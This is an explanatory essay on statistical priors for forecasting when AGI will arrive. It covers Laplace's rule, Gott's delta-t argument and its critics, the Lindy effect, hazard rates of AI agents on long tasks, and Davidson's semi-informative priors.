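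Wagenmakers and colleagues illustrate the rule with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have checked it up to 4 × 10^18 without finding an exception. Laplace's rule would give even odds of an exception among the next 2 × 10^18 even numbers, which few mathematicians would accept. Haldane's rule makes it almost certain that there is none, and in this example it is a serious hypothesis from the outset that the event never happens.

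The results for AGI are much less believable. All the figures below start from the end of 2026 and use 70 empty years.

| Rule | Chance in 2027 | Chance by end of 2036 | Chance by end of 2100 | Chance of never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, yearly trials | 1.4% | 12.3% | 51% | 0 |
| Jeffreys prior, yearly trials | 0.7% | 6.4% | 30% | 0 |
| Time-invariant rule | 1.4% | 12.5% | 51% | 0 |
| Haldane, yearly trials | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 98.6% |

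Starting with even odds on "never" is too pessimistic for AGI, given that brains exist, but a smaller weight doesn't solve the problem. A forecaster who starts with 2% on "never" and 98% on Laplace's rule has 59% on "never" after seventy failures. The shift toward impossibility is this large because the rule gives a high probability of success on the first trial, and Davidson used it to argue against Sempere's defence of the rule. For a forecaster who starts with 20% on impossibility, Davidson gave a figure of 92% for 2020, while a calculation with 64 failures gives 94%.

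The choice of unit matters again once "never" has some weight. With 2% on "never" and yearly trials, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 5%. With monthly trials it is 0.7%, because they put even more probability on early success, so the years without AGI shift even more weight to "never". Neyman reached the time-invariant rule by shrinking the trials toward zero length, and in that limit any starting weight on "never", however small, grows to 100%. A forecaster who wants to allow for "never" therefore has to judge, from something other than the count of empty years, how long such an event would take if it were possible.

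## Gott's delta-t argument and its critics

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the time-invariant rule, T/(T + t), in *Nature* in 1993, before Sevilla and Erdil derived it. Gott (1997), in *A grim reckoning*, describes first reasoning this way as a tourist at the Berlin Wall in the summer of 1969, when it was eight years old and he wondered how long it would last. He had not timed his visit to see the Wall go up or come down, so he assumed he was seeing it at a random moment in its life, with a 50% chance of being somewhere in the middle half. At the start of the middle half, a quarter of the Wall's life is over, so its future is three times as long as its past. At the end, its future is a third as long as its past. Gott therefore told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

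The 1993 paper calls this the delta-t argument and uses 95% in place of 50%:

1. A thing begins at one date and ends at another, and we can observe it only between the two.
2. If nothing is special about the present moment, the fraction of the thing's lifetime that has already gone by is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.
3. There is therefore a 95% chance that this fraction lies between 1/40 and 39/40.
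4. At 1/40, the future is 39 times as long as the past. At 39/40, it is 1/39 as long.

Gott's argument gives 95% confidence that something will last for another 1/39 to 39 times as long as it has lasted already. In his best-known example, he applied it to our own species, which is 200,000 years old and so gets between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. The argument rests on what he calls the Copernican principle, the presumption that an observer's place and time are not special.

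The same reasoning gives a probability for any length of future. The future is at least Y times the past exactly when the elapsed fraction is at most 1/(1 + Y), so

P(future ≥ Y × past) = 1/(1 + Y)

With T years elapsed and t years to come, Y is t/T, and the right-hand side becomes T/(T + t).

### The Bayesian version

The steps above don't use the forecaster's prior beliefs about the thing's lifetime, as a critic soon pointed out in *Nature*. Gott answered in 1994 with a prior. In Ord's account, the forecaster begins with a probability density for the total lifetime T proportional to 1/T, the same scale-free form that Sevilla and Erdil used for rates. When she finds the thing at age a, she rules out every lifetime shorter than a. She then reweights the remaining lifetimes by the chance of finding the thing at that age, which is proportional to 1/T because something that lasts T years can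 be found at any time during those T years.

Multiplying the two factors gives a density proportional to 1/T², or a/T² once it is scaled to total 1. The chance that T exceeds (1 + Y)a is then 1/(1 + Y), as before.

Without the second 1/T, the forecast would be that everything lasts forever, the same trouble that Sevilla and Erdil cured with a virtual success.

Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, compares his delta-t argument to a puzzle from Harold Jeffreys. A traveller in an unfamiliar town boards the first tram he sees, which is number 100. He wants to estimate how many trams the town has, given that they are numbered from 1 upward. If the prior probability of n trams is proportional to 1/n, there is an even chance that the town has 200 or more. The traveller would get the same answer by assuming that he was as likely to board a tram from the first half of the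 numbers as from the second.

In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, the philosophers Monton and Kierland think the best case for the 1/T prior comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who showed that it gives the same numerical forecast whether the clock reads ten minutes or ten years. They also show that the resulting rule agrees with ordinary updating. If a geyser has been erupting for ten minutes and continues for ten more, conditioning the first forecast on those extra minutes gives the same answer as applying the rule afresh at twenty. This removes one objection from an earlier paper, *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (2001), in which Monton and Roush argued that some versions of the argument conflict with Bayesian conditioning. They had also objected that it wrongly assumes the human race won't last forever. In a note added in 2005, Monton wrote that he had come to think Gott's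 argument "mostly right" where there is no other information.

### Caves on knowing the age

The physicist Carlton Caves thought Gott's delta-t argument was mostly wrong. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), he argues that it gives no forecast to someone who knows how old the thing is.

Suppose that equal numbers of processes last 10 years and 100 years, and that they start at random dates. A visitor who arrives at a random date is ten times as likely to find a given 100-year process under way as a given 10-year one. But a 100-year process that is under way is only a tenth as likely to be in its fifth year as a 10-year process that is under way. These two factors cancel, so when she finds a process in its fifth year, it is still equally likely to be of either kind, and she has learned only that it did not end sooner.

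If a process lasts ten times as long, an observer who finds it in progress is a tenth as likely to find it at its current age, but the observer is ten times as likely to find it in progress at all. Gott's Bayesian version includes the first factor and leaves out the second. Bostrom (2002) makes the same criticism in *The Doomsday Argument*, arguing that an observer who might have looked before the process began or after it ended, and finds it in progress, has some reason to think that it lasts a long time. When both factors are included, they cancel, and the forecast is the prior with the past dates removed, which is the ordinary conditioning rule S(t)/S(s). This rule gives Gott's formula only if the prior density falls as 1/T².

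Caves accepts the random-moment reasoning when a thing's age is unknown. If a 30-minute timer is ticking and its face is hidden, every split between past and future is equally likely. Once the face shows that 20 minutes have passed, exactly 10 remain, whereas Gott's formula gives a two-thirds chance of at least 10 more and a one-third chance of at least 40. Gott knew in 1969 that the Berlin Wall dated from 1961. In Caves's view, he should have started with his existing beliefs about how long it would last and ruled out lifetimes shorter than eight years.

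Gott agrees that anyone who knows the distribution of lifetimes should proceed as Caves says, but his reply concerns someone who doesn't know even the typical lifetime. He returns to the tram example and supposes that the traveller is in his home town. Large towns are home to more people, so a home town is likely to be larger than a town picked at random, which matches Caves's factor of ten. But if the traveller has no idea how large towns usually are, and puts a scale-free prior on their average size, the distribution for home towns is still proportional to 1/n. Monton and Kierland argue more simply that the 1/T prior can describe the things a person comes across, rather than all the things that ever exist, in which case it already includes the extra weight on long-lived things. They add that rationality doesn't require either choice.

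Gott and his critics disagree less than they seem to. In a second paper, *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) shows that a 1/T² prior over all things amounts to a 1/T prior over the things one finds in progress, and calls Gott's rule "your best bet" when no time scale can be identified. The remaining dispute is over how often that happens, and Caves thinks it is rare. The journal *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, so Gott's formula gave it an even chance of lasting another 123 years. If a journal's fortunes instead change on the scale of a human lifetime, with a constant hazard of 1 in 60 a year, the chance is 13%.

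Caves seems right that the Copernican principle gives no information about how long things last, so the forecast has to come from the prior. Gott's formula is then reasonable only for a forecaster who has no idea of the timescale.

### Six old dogs

Caves also offered Gott a bet. In December 1999 he drew up a notarized list of 24 dogs belonging to people in his physics department, and picked out the six that were more than ten years old. Gott's formula gives each dog an even chance of living to twice its current age. For each of the six, Caves offered to pay Gott $2,000 if the dog lived that long, and Gott would pay him $1,000 if it did not. Gott would gain $3,000 on average by his own formula, with only an 11% chance of a net loss.

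Gott turned down the bet, telling Physics World "I don't do bets" in *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000). He also called it unfair, because his formula applied to a dog picked at random from the 24 and Caves had picked the six oldest. He said that by the time all 24 had died, the 95% interval would have been right about 95% of the time. When Caves checked in 2008, all six dogs had died before reaching twice their listed ages, so Gott would have lost $6,000 if he had accepted.

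Gott's predictions were nevertheless on course to be right for at least 22 of the 24 dogs. All 24 were still alive in April 2000, so each had passed its lower limit of 1/39 of its age. Only two puppies, Brandy and Koko, were young enough that they might pass the upper limit.

Gott's defence concedes a lot, though. He adds that the formula should work for the reader's own dog, since that dog is unlikely to be special. This reasoning fails once the reader considers the dog's age, because a twelve-year-old dog belongs with the six that Caves picked. The same problem arises in nearly every forecast, since the forecaster needs to know a thing's age to use the formula.

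### Plays and world leaders

Gott had run larger tests. On 27 May 1993, the day his paper came out, 44 plays and musicals were running on and off Broadway. He telephoned each theatre to ask how long its show had been open, then waited for the shows to close. *Marisol* had run for 7 days and lasted 10 more; *Cats* had run for 3,885 days and lasted another 2,663. Ord reports that 42 of the 44 had closed by 2016, all within their 95% intervals.

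Gott also took the 313 heads of state and government who were in power that day. By his 2007 count the interval had been right for 295 of them and wrong for 17, with one undecided, a success rate of 94.55%. (This assumes that nobody stays in office past the age of 100.)

These scores are close to what Gott predicted, but they are weak evidence for the formula. In *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, Sober compares such tests to checking that a coin is fair by seeing whether a hundred tosses give between 1% and 99% heads. The wide interval also makes it easy to miss what the formula implies about long runs. By the end of November 1999, *Cats* had been running for 6,263 days, so the formula gave it a 1 in 5 chance of lasting at least another 68 years, but it closed within ten months.

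A worse problem is that we should expect a score of about 95% however long plays and leaders last. In a country where everybody dies on their 80th birthday and there are equal numbers of people of every age, Gott's interval would be right for everyone between 2 and 78. That is exactly 95% of the population, even though each year of age takes one year off the time remaining. So a good score on everything that happens to be running on one day doesn't show that older things have longer futures.

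Ord makes the point with the simplest form of the rule, which estimates that a person will live as many more years as they have lived already. If we make that estimate for every person in every year of their life, half the estimates will be too low and half too high, whatever the pattern of deaths. The rule is perfectly calibrated in this sense, but it can still be badly wrong about each person. In the country of 80-year lives, it predicts 10 more years for a child of 10, who has 70 left, and 70 more for a man of 70, who has 10 left. Anyone who knows a person's age therefore knows whether the estimate is too low or too high. The median remaining lifetime for people of a given age is just as well calibrated and has the smallest average error. The two estimates are the same only if lifetimes follow one particular Pareto distribution, in which long lifetimes stay fairly likely.

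Gott had noticed some of this himself. He calculated from world population tables that the interval would be right for 96% of the people alive in 1993, and that it would work best for the middle-aged and less well for the very young and very old.

A test relevant to forecasting has to compare things of different known ages. Gott cites one such test, a study of 2,256 leaders by Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle. They found that time already spent in power was a better predictor of a leader's remaining time in power than any other variable they examined. At least for leaders, this supports the idea that older things have longer futures far more strongly than the 94% figure does.

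### Special moments and extra knowledge

Gott did not intend the formula to apply in every case. He warns against using it at a friend's wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin.

Monton and Kierland use visits to a park of geysers to show that Gott's formula fails when the reason for looking at something is tied to how far along it is. In one example, a ranger takes a visitor to see a geyser at the one moment when it shoots purple liquid. The moment is special, but the argument still works because the visitor has no idea whether it tends to come early or late in an eruption. In another, every geyser erupts for either an hour or years, and a tour bus brings the visitor to watch an eruption start. Seeing the first few minutes gives her no evidence about how long it will last, because she would have seen them either way. If the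 bus had just happened to pass a geyser a few minutes into its eruption, she would have had some evidence for the shorter time.

Someone who arrives at a random moment may still know too much. Bostrom imagines a terrorist who knows that the explosives for Stonehenge are already in the truck, and who would be foolish to give the monument thousands of years on the strength of its age. Gott's answer is that better information should narrow the forecast without refuting it, much as a sharper telescope finds an X-ray source in a small box inside the large box that a cruder telescope had marked. His example is Bill Clinton, who had been president for 127 days in May 1993:

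| Basis of the 95% forecast | Further days in office |
|---|---|
| Gott's formula | 3 to 4,953 |
| Terms of earlier presidents | 72 to 4,295 |
| Constitutional limits, elections, deaths and resignations | 226 to 2,796 |

Clinton left after 2,795 days, which is inside all three intervals. But the forecasts disagree more than the nested intervals suggest. The formula gives a 64% chance that Clinton would be gone within 226 days, while the most detailed forecast gives at most 5%, so anyone planning for the next eight months would have had to choose between them.

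Sober objects to having a default at all. He argues that it is an empirical claim that we are looking at a random moment, and that the claim's detailed consequences look false. For example, the Soviet Union was about 50 years old in 1969, and the formula implies that one in forty such regimes will last more than another 1,950 years. For biological groups, Sober cites the biologist Leigh Van Valen's evidence that a genus or family's chance of dying out does not depend on how long it has already lasted. Sober thinks most biologists would respond to the suggestion that we use Gott's formula when we have no data by saying that we should collect some.

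Monton and Kierland object that data may be unavailable, or may arrive only after a forecast is needed. If a visitor who knew nothing about geysers saw one stop after ten seconds and another stop after millions of years, they argue, the second would surely surprise her more. They give up the exact numbers but defend what they call a "Gott-like shift", in which a longer past should, in many cases, lead us to expect a longer future. We can reasonably expect a couple married for years to stay together longer than a couple married for a few weeks, even though no one should give newlyweds an even chance of separating within the next minute. For adult lifespans the shift goes the other way, since the old have fewer years left than the young. The prior determines the direction of the shift, and in the terms used earlier, a Gott-like shift is a falling effective hazard.

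### Two plays at once

The philosopher Brian Weatherson (2007), in *Against the Copernicans*, gives a short argument that the formula contradicts itself. Say that play A has been running for 100 weeks and play B for 10. There is also a third thing to forecast, the period in which both plays are running, and it too is 10 weeks old. For 10 weeks from now the formula gives:

- A still running: 100/110, or 91%
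- B still running: 10/20, or 50%
- both still running: 10/20, or 50%

If B is running with probability 50% and both are running with probability 50%, then A is certain to be running whenever B is. The same holds for any two ages and any future date. The formula therefore implies, from the plays' ages alone, that the older one is certain not to close first. Weatherson calls this absurd.

Readers replied in the comments that the formula is for things we know nothing about, and we know that the third period depends on the other two. If the plays are independent, the chance that both are running should be 91% × 50%, or about 45%. Weatherson answered that if knowing an event's definition counts as special knowledge, the formula never applies. That goes too far, because a forecaster can consistently apply the formula to each play and multiply the results. But she still has to decide which descriptions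 of the situation get the scale-free prior, and the Copernican principle doesn't determine that choice.

### From lifetimes to waiting

Gott has also used the formula to forecast events, by applying it to the length of the wait. In 1996 the journalist James Glanz asked him when the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917, would win another. *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything* (Glanz 2000) reports that Gott was 95% confident they would not win in the next two years but would win before the year 5077, if the team still existed. They won in 2005. In October 1999, after 723 days without a record one-day fall in the Dow Jones share index, Gott said that the wait would end between that November and the end of 2076. The next record fall came in April 2000.

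Both forecasts came true, but Caves points out that the formula gave the White Sox only a 10% chance of winning by 2005, compared with 26% if all 30 clubs had equal chances each year. For the Chicago Cubs, who in 2008 had gone 99 years without a title, the formula gave a 50% chance of at least another 99 years without one. Under equal chances that probability was 3.5%, and the Cubs won in 2016.

For AGI, 70 years of waiting by the end of 2026 give a 95% interval for the end of the wait that runs from late 2028 to the year 4756. That range is too wide to plan around. The formula's 12.5% chance that the wait ends by the end of 2036 is more useful. Gott counts a thing as over when it stops or when no one is left to observe it, whichever comes first, and the White Sox and Dow forecasts carried similar conditions. A wait for AGI could end because people gave up or died out, so 12.5% is at best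 an upper limit on the chance of AGI itself.

Forecasters also have to choose when the wait for AGI began, whereas the Wall went up in 1961 and the White Sox last won in 1917. Counting from 1956 gives the 12.5%. Counting from 2012, when deep neural networks began to dominate image recognition, gives 42%. Counting from 1837, when Charles Babbage described a general-purpose mechanical computer, gives 5%. A forecaster can defend any of these dates by saying what she counts as a serious attempt, but that takes knowledge of the field, which the formula was supposed to do without.

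Weatherson's puzzle also arises here. Suppose people started work on AGI in 1956 and on some newer goal in 2012. The period of pursuing both goals without achieving either began in 2012, and so did the period of pursuing the newer goal without achieving it, so the formula gives both periods the same chance of lasting to any future date. The formula therefore implies that AGI cannot arrive while the newer goal is unmet, which nobody should believe on the basis of two starting dates.

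The random-moment assumption is weaker for AGI than it was for the Wall. Gott's holiday had nothing to do with the Wall's prospects, but people ask when AGI will arrive largely because they have seen AI improve and think the wait may be nearly over. If such questions become more common toward the end of a wait, the moment of asking is more likely to be late in the wait. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate of asking is proportional to the fraction of the wait that has passed. The chance that the remaining wait is at least Y times the past wait is then 1/(1 + Y)², instead of 1/(1 + Y) under Gott's assumption. This change raises the chance that the wait ends by 2036 from 12.5% to 23% and cuts the median remaining wait from 70 years to 29.

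Interest can also run high at the start, as it did among the hopeful organizers of the Dartmouth conference. A forecaster who asked then was more like a wedding guest, who sees a marriage at its beginning rather than at a random time. Excitement has therefore not always meant that a technology was about to arrive. How far to correct for it depends on how often past bursts of interest in a technology came shortly before its arrival, and a forecaster who had that record would do better to forecast from it directly.

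## The Lindy effect and falling hazard rates

Under Gott's formula, the median remaining wait always equals the time already elapsed. This is one version of the Lindy effect. In the broad sense, the Lindy effect means that a thing's expected remaining life grows as it ages. In the narrow sense, its expected remaining life equals its age, so a book that has been in print for 40 years should stay in print for about 40 more. In an arrival forecast, the lifetime is the length of the wait.

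The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot stated a narrow version of the effect in 1982, about the length of a person's collected works. He called it Lindy's Law, after a 1964 article by Albert Goldman on the show-business talk at Lindy's, a New York delicatessen. That talk was nearly the opposite of Mandelbrot's law. It held that a comedian has a fixed stock of material, so a weekly television show uses it up and shortens his career. In *Antifragile* (2012), Nassim Taleb extended the law to anything without a natural limit on its lifespan, such as a book or a technology. Taleb took long survival as a sign of robustness and was especially interested in things that shocks make stronger. Ord shows that the effect doesn't require anything to become stronger.

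### What the exponent implies

"Expected" can refer to the mean or the median, and here they give different laws. Eliazar (2017), in *Lindy’s Law*, links the effect to the Pareto distribution. If the mean remaining life is the same multiple of age at every age, lifetimes must have the survival function

S(t) = (t₀/t)^α, for t ≥ t₀

where t₀ is the shortest possible lifetime and α is the exponent. The hazard rate is α/t, so it halves whenever the age doubles. The mean remaining life is the age divided by α − 1, provided that α is above 1. The median remaining life is the age times 2^(1/α) − 1.

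| Exponent | Mean remaining wait | Median remaining wait | Median after 70 empty years | Chance of arrival in the next 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Equal to time elapsed | 0.41 × time elapsed | 29 years | 23% |
| 1 | Infinite | Equal to time elapsed | 70 years | 12.5% |
| 1/2 | Infinite | 3 × time elapsed | 210 years | 6.5% |

The mean and median remaining lifetime can't both equal the current age, so anyone who holds the narrow version has to choose one. Mandelbrot's wording suggests the mean, which implies an exponent of 2, while Gott's formula has an exponent of 1. The Jeffreys prior put the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at 6.4%, close to the bottom row, because its survival function also falls roughly as one over the square root of time.

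*The longer it has taken, the longer it will take* applies the distribution to an unfinished project. If the exponent is 2 and no project takes less than a year, a new project should take two years on average. One still unfinished after three years should take another three on average.

With an exponent of 1 or less, the mean depends entirely on waits far longer than any on record, so Ord has more confidence in medians. Taleb has proposed a mechanism that gives an exponent of 1/2, in which a thing's robustness drifts up and down at random and its life ends when robustness falls below some minimum. Applied to research, this would mean the distance to the goal is as likely to grow as to shrink. Any steady progress would eventually cut off the long tail.

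### Averaging over constant rates

Ord's central result starts from an event with a constant hazard rate λ that the forecaster doesn't know. She considers every rate from 0 up to some maximum M equally likely. For a known rate, the survival function would be e^(−λt). Averaging over the possible rates gives

S(t) = (1/M) ∫₀^M e^(−λt) dλ = (1 − e^(−Mt)) / (Mt)

When Mt is large, e^(−Mt) is close to zero, so S(t) is close to 1/(Mt). This is a Pareto tail with exponent 1, and the effective hazard approaches 1/t. As with the easy, hard and impossible problems, the effective hazard falls even though every rate she considers is constant.

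The 1/t factor arises because t years without the event nearly rule out rates well above 1/t but take almost no weight from rates well below it. The remaining weight is therefore roughly the share of the original range below 1/t, which is 1/(Mt).

If the maximum is 10% a year, the effective hazard starts at 5%, falls to 4.2% after ten years without the event, and reaches 1.4% after seventy, when the median remaining wait is 70 years. If the maximum is 1% a year, seventy years are too few for the approximation to hold. The effective hazard at that point is 0.44% and the median remaining wait is 187 years. So a forecaster who already thinks the problem is hard shouldn't expect the remaining wait to match the elapsed one until several centuries have passed.

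The exponent depends on how much weight the prior gives to rates near zero. It is 1 if the prior density is flat there and 2 if the density rises from zero in proportion to the rate, because the second prior gives less weight to very low rates.

*The Median Residual Lifetime*, a paper in *Operations Research* that uses strike lengths as its example, shows that the median remaining life grows linearly only if the prior over constant rates is a gamma distribution, a family that includes the exponential. The curve 5/(5 + t), which described one of the three forecasters with the same median, is an example because it results from an exponential prior over rates with a mean of 20% a year.

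A 1/t tail can also arise without constant rates. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that improves it. An exponent sets how much each improvement speeds up the next. If the exponent is above zero, the explosion is certain, but when the exponent is small, the typical wait is roughly proportional to its inverse. The chance of waiting longer than t is therefore about the chance that the exponent is below some constant divided by t. If exponents near zero are about equally likely, that chance falls as 1/t and the mean wait is infinite. Li and colleagues don't offer their numbers as forecasts of AI development.

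### Rising rates, and where the effect stops

The effective hazard can fall even when the true hazard rises. Ord lets the true hazard grow as a power of time, λt^β, with λ again uniform between 0 and a maximum. The averaged survival function then falls as 1/t^(β+1), so the effective hazard approaches (β + 1)/t. If the true hazard grows in proportion to time, β is 1 and the exponent is 2. After seventy years the effective hazard is about 2.9% a year, twice the figure for a constant true hazard, but it is still falling. The hazard rises each year under any given λ, but each year without the event shifts weight toward smaller values of λ, which more than offsets the rise.

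The effect disappears if the hazard grows exponentially, as λe^(gt) with a known growth rate g. The averaged survival function eventually falls as e^(−gt), and the effective hazard settles at g. With growth of 5% a year, the forecaster ends up with a 5% annual hazard and a median remaining wait of about 14 years, however long she has waited. Ord suggests that this may be why human lifespans don't show the Lindy effect, since the risk of death rises exponentially in later life.

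A known minimum rate also ends the effect. If the forecaster is certain that the chance is at least 0.5% a year, the effective hazard can't fall below 0.5%, and the median remaining wait can't exceed 139 years. For AGI, the forecaster would have to be certain that researchers will keep working on approaches with a real chance of success, and seventy years without AGI can't justify that certainty.

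### A real decline or a better estimate

Researchers on one problem might try their best ideas first, so the true chance of success falls each year. On another problem, the chance might be constant but unknown, so the forecaster's estimate of it falls with each year without success. If the two declines follow the same curve, both problems have the same survival function. Seventy years without success are then equally likely under either explanation, so observing them doesn't change the odds between the two.

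Whether the rate is constant or really falling doesn't affect a forecast based on elapsed time alone, but it matters once the forecaster learns something else. If the rate is constant, a reliable estimate of it makes the length of the wait irrelevant, whereas if the rate has really been falling, she still needs to know how far along the decline is.

Observing many cases once each may not settle the question either. Each radioactive isotope has a constant decay rate, but a mixture of isotopes decays ever more slowly because the less stable atoms tend to decay first. Among many insects, frogs and grasses, the death rate is highest early in life, so for a time the survivors' expected remaining lives grow. This pattern doesn't show whether individuals get tougher or the weak ones die first. Telling these explanations apart would require inspecting each object closely or running repeated experiments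 on the same one, according to Ord, and the first arrival of AGI can't be repeated.

### AI agents on long tasks

Experiments on AI agents can be repeated. METR gives agents tasks and estimates how long each would take a human. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. We can treat failure as the event and measure time by how long the task would take a human. Ord had proposed a constant hazard rate as the default, but he gives it up in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton.

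Hamilton fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, whose survival function is e^(−(t/s)^k). The parameter s sets the time scale, and the shape k determines whether the hazard is constant (k = 1), falling (k < 1) or rising (k > 1). For every AI model, k was below 1. Ord puts the typical value at about 0.6, compared with 0.37 for humans.

For an agent with a one-hour horizon, a constant hazard gives a 25% chance of success on a two-hour task and 6% on a four-hour task, while a Weibull with k = 0.6 gives 35% and 20%. On a 15-minute task, the constant hazard gives the higher chance, 84% compared with 74%. The data are thin for very short and very long tasks. METR's own curve fits slightly better overall than the Weibull, but its estimate of the task length an agent can complete with 99% reliability is twenty times the Weibull's.

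*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao 2026) shows that these fits can't establish that the hazard falls during a task. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If each has its own constant hazard, the success curve across tasks is an average of exponentials, so the hazard appears to fall, as it does with Ord's averaging. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varied difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53. Even a hazard that rises within every task can produce such a result.

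Repeated runs of the same task help because differences in difficulty between tasks make runs of the same task succeed or fail together. In Zhao's model, the chance that four runs of a task all succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task 4^(1/k) times as long, where k now describes the hazard within a task. If that hazard is constant (k = 1), the 50% horizon for four straight successes should be a quarter of the ordinary one. If the hazard falls, the horizon should be shorter still. Zhao cites fits to METR's data in which the ordinary horizon was, on average, only about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the horizon for four straight successes. This implies a k of about 1.6, which means the hazard rises as the task goes on.

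But that reading assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps would be on their own. Zhao tested this in four experiments with two open models. In each experiment, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. The task was synthetic, so we can't infer how large the problem is in METR's data, but the result leaves in doubt whether the hazard rate rises or falls during a task. Hamilton's result describes how success varies with task length, and is weak evidence that agents become more reliable as they work.

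### A Pareto forecast for AGI

In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) used a Pareto distribution to forecast when people would have a clear idea of how much more progress AGI requires, rather than when AGI would arrive. They compare AGI to an aircraft and write that "we predict when it will start taxiing to the runway" (introduction, quoted in *New Paper*, 2013, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein was a research associate). The choice makes sense for an elapsed-time prior because once people can measure how much progress remains, they have better evidence than the length of the wait.

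They argued for the Pareto distribution partly from Laplace's rule with an unknown constant hazard, which is the averaging described above. They also argued from dimensional analysis, which, like Sevilla and Erdil's later rule, requires that the unit of time not matter.

Fallenstein and Mennen gave a 20% chance that taxiing would start between 40 and 90 years later. An exponent of 1 with about 60 years elapsed reproduces this figure, because the chance of still waiting falls from 60/100 after 40 years to 60/150 after 90. The same curve gives a one-third chance within 30 years and a median date of about 2073.

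The Pareto distribution also puts a lot of probability on the near future, about 14% on the first ten years. A normal distribution with the same 60-year median and a standard deviation of 20 years would put less than 1% there. That is why the paper, as quoted by MIRI, concluded that a Pareto distribution calls for "a much greater emphasis on short-term strategies".

The curve gave an 18% chance that taxiing would start by the end of 2026. It is hard to judge whether it has started, because "a clear idea" has no agreed threshold. People were trying to measure the distance well before 2013. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model dec 2025 update* (2025) recounts how Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain's processing speed and in 1988 predicted AGI for 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra based a forecast on the computation needed to train a brain rather than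 run one. METR's time horizons now directly measure what agents can do.

Forecasters such as Lifland and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still disagree by decades about how far these measures have to go, so taxiing in the strict sense has probably not begun.

If it hasn't, the 2013 curve now gives a median remaining wait of 73 years, up from 60. Meanwhile, over one five-year period, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years until AGI to about 5. The Pareto model could only lengthen the wait because, like Laplace's rule, it ignores what AI has learned to do. Coefficient Giving's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, which presents Davidson's later prior for AGI itself, also leaves out the achievements of AI research, but it draws on analogous historical cases and the growth of research effort. Its central estimate is about an 8%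 chance of AGI by 2036.

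## Semi-informative priors for the arrival of AGI

Imagine that a forecaster went into isolation in 1956. Once a year she hears how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and that AGI still hasn't arrived. In March 2021 Davidson asked what chance she should give AGI of arriving by the end of 2036. Unlike Laplace's rule, she allows for how rarely ambitious research succeeds in its first year. But she has never seen an AI system do anything, so she can't judge how close researchers have come. Davidson's name for her forecast is a semi-informative prior, and it has four inputs:

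- The first-trial probability is the chance that the very first trial succeeds.
- The number of virtual successes sets how fast that chance falls as failures accumulate.
- The start date is the point from which failures count.
- The trial definition fixes what one trial is, such as a calendar year or a 1% increase in computing power.

### The formula and the 4% case

Where Laplace's rule has one virtual success and one virtual failure, Davidson lets both numbers vary. With v virtual successes, f virtual failures and n real failures, the next trial succeeds with probability v/(v + f + n). Before any real trials this is v/(v + f), the first-trial probability. If we write that as 1/N, then v + f = vN, and the formula becomes

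P(next trial succeeds, given n failures) = 1/(N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2 and v = 1, and the Jeffreys prior is N = 2 and v = 1/2.

In the central calendar-year case, the first-trial probability is 1/300, the count starts in 1956, and there is one virtual success. After 64 failures, the chance for 2021 is 1/364. When v is 1, the chance that k more trials all fail is (N − 1 + n)/(N − 1 + n + k). For the 16 years to the end of 2036 that is 363/379, which leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI. (Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the framework, gives 4% as the first-trial probability itself. That is a slip, since a first-trial probability of 4% would imply a 15% chance by 2036.)

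Six more years of failure barely move this estimate:

| | End of 2020, 64 failures | End of 2026, 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the next year | 0.275% | 0.270% |
| Chance in the next 16 years | 4.22% | 4.16% |
| Chance by the end of 2036 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Median remaining wait | 363 years | 369 years |

Under the rule, AGI had only a 1.6% chance of arriving in those six years, so its absence is only weak evidence about when it will arrive. The chance of AGI by 2036 has fallen because six fewer years remain.

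### Virtual successes and the start date

Fewer virtual successes make each failure count for more. Davidson shows the effect for a first-trial probability of 1/100:

| Virtual successes | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance on the next trial after 50 failures | 1/600 | 1/200 | 1/150 | 1/125 | 1/105 |
| Chance on the next trial after 100 failures | 1/1,100 | 1/300 | 1/200 | 1/150 | 1/110 |

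Someone who expected a 1 in 100 chance of AGI each year shouldn't drop her estimate to 1 in 600 after 50 failures, unless she had thought AGI would be either very easy or very hard. But if the true rate is 1 in 100, a run of 100 failures has only a 37% chance, so such a run should lower her estimate by more than it would with ten virtual successes. Davidson therefore prefers to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the choice makes little difference. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 3.6% with 0.5 virtual successes and 5.2% with an unlimited number, which amounts to a constant hazard.

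The number of virtual successes is also the exponent of the Pareto tail that the forecast approaches as failures accumulate. With one virtual success, the forecast therefore approaches Gott's formula, but only once the failures far outnumber N. At 70 failures and N = 300, the median remaining wait is still more than five times the wait so far.

The start date matters little for a similar reason. Davidson considers 2000, roughly when $1 billion could first buy as much computing power as a human brain has, and 1650, when philosophers were trying to turn reasoning into a system of symbols. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, these dates give a 4.8% and a 2.3% chance of AGI by 2036. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, gives 0.2%.

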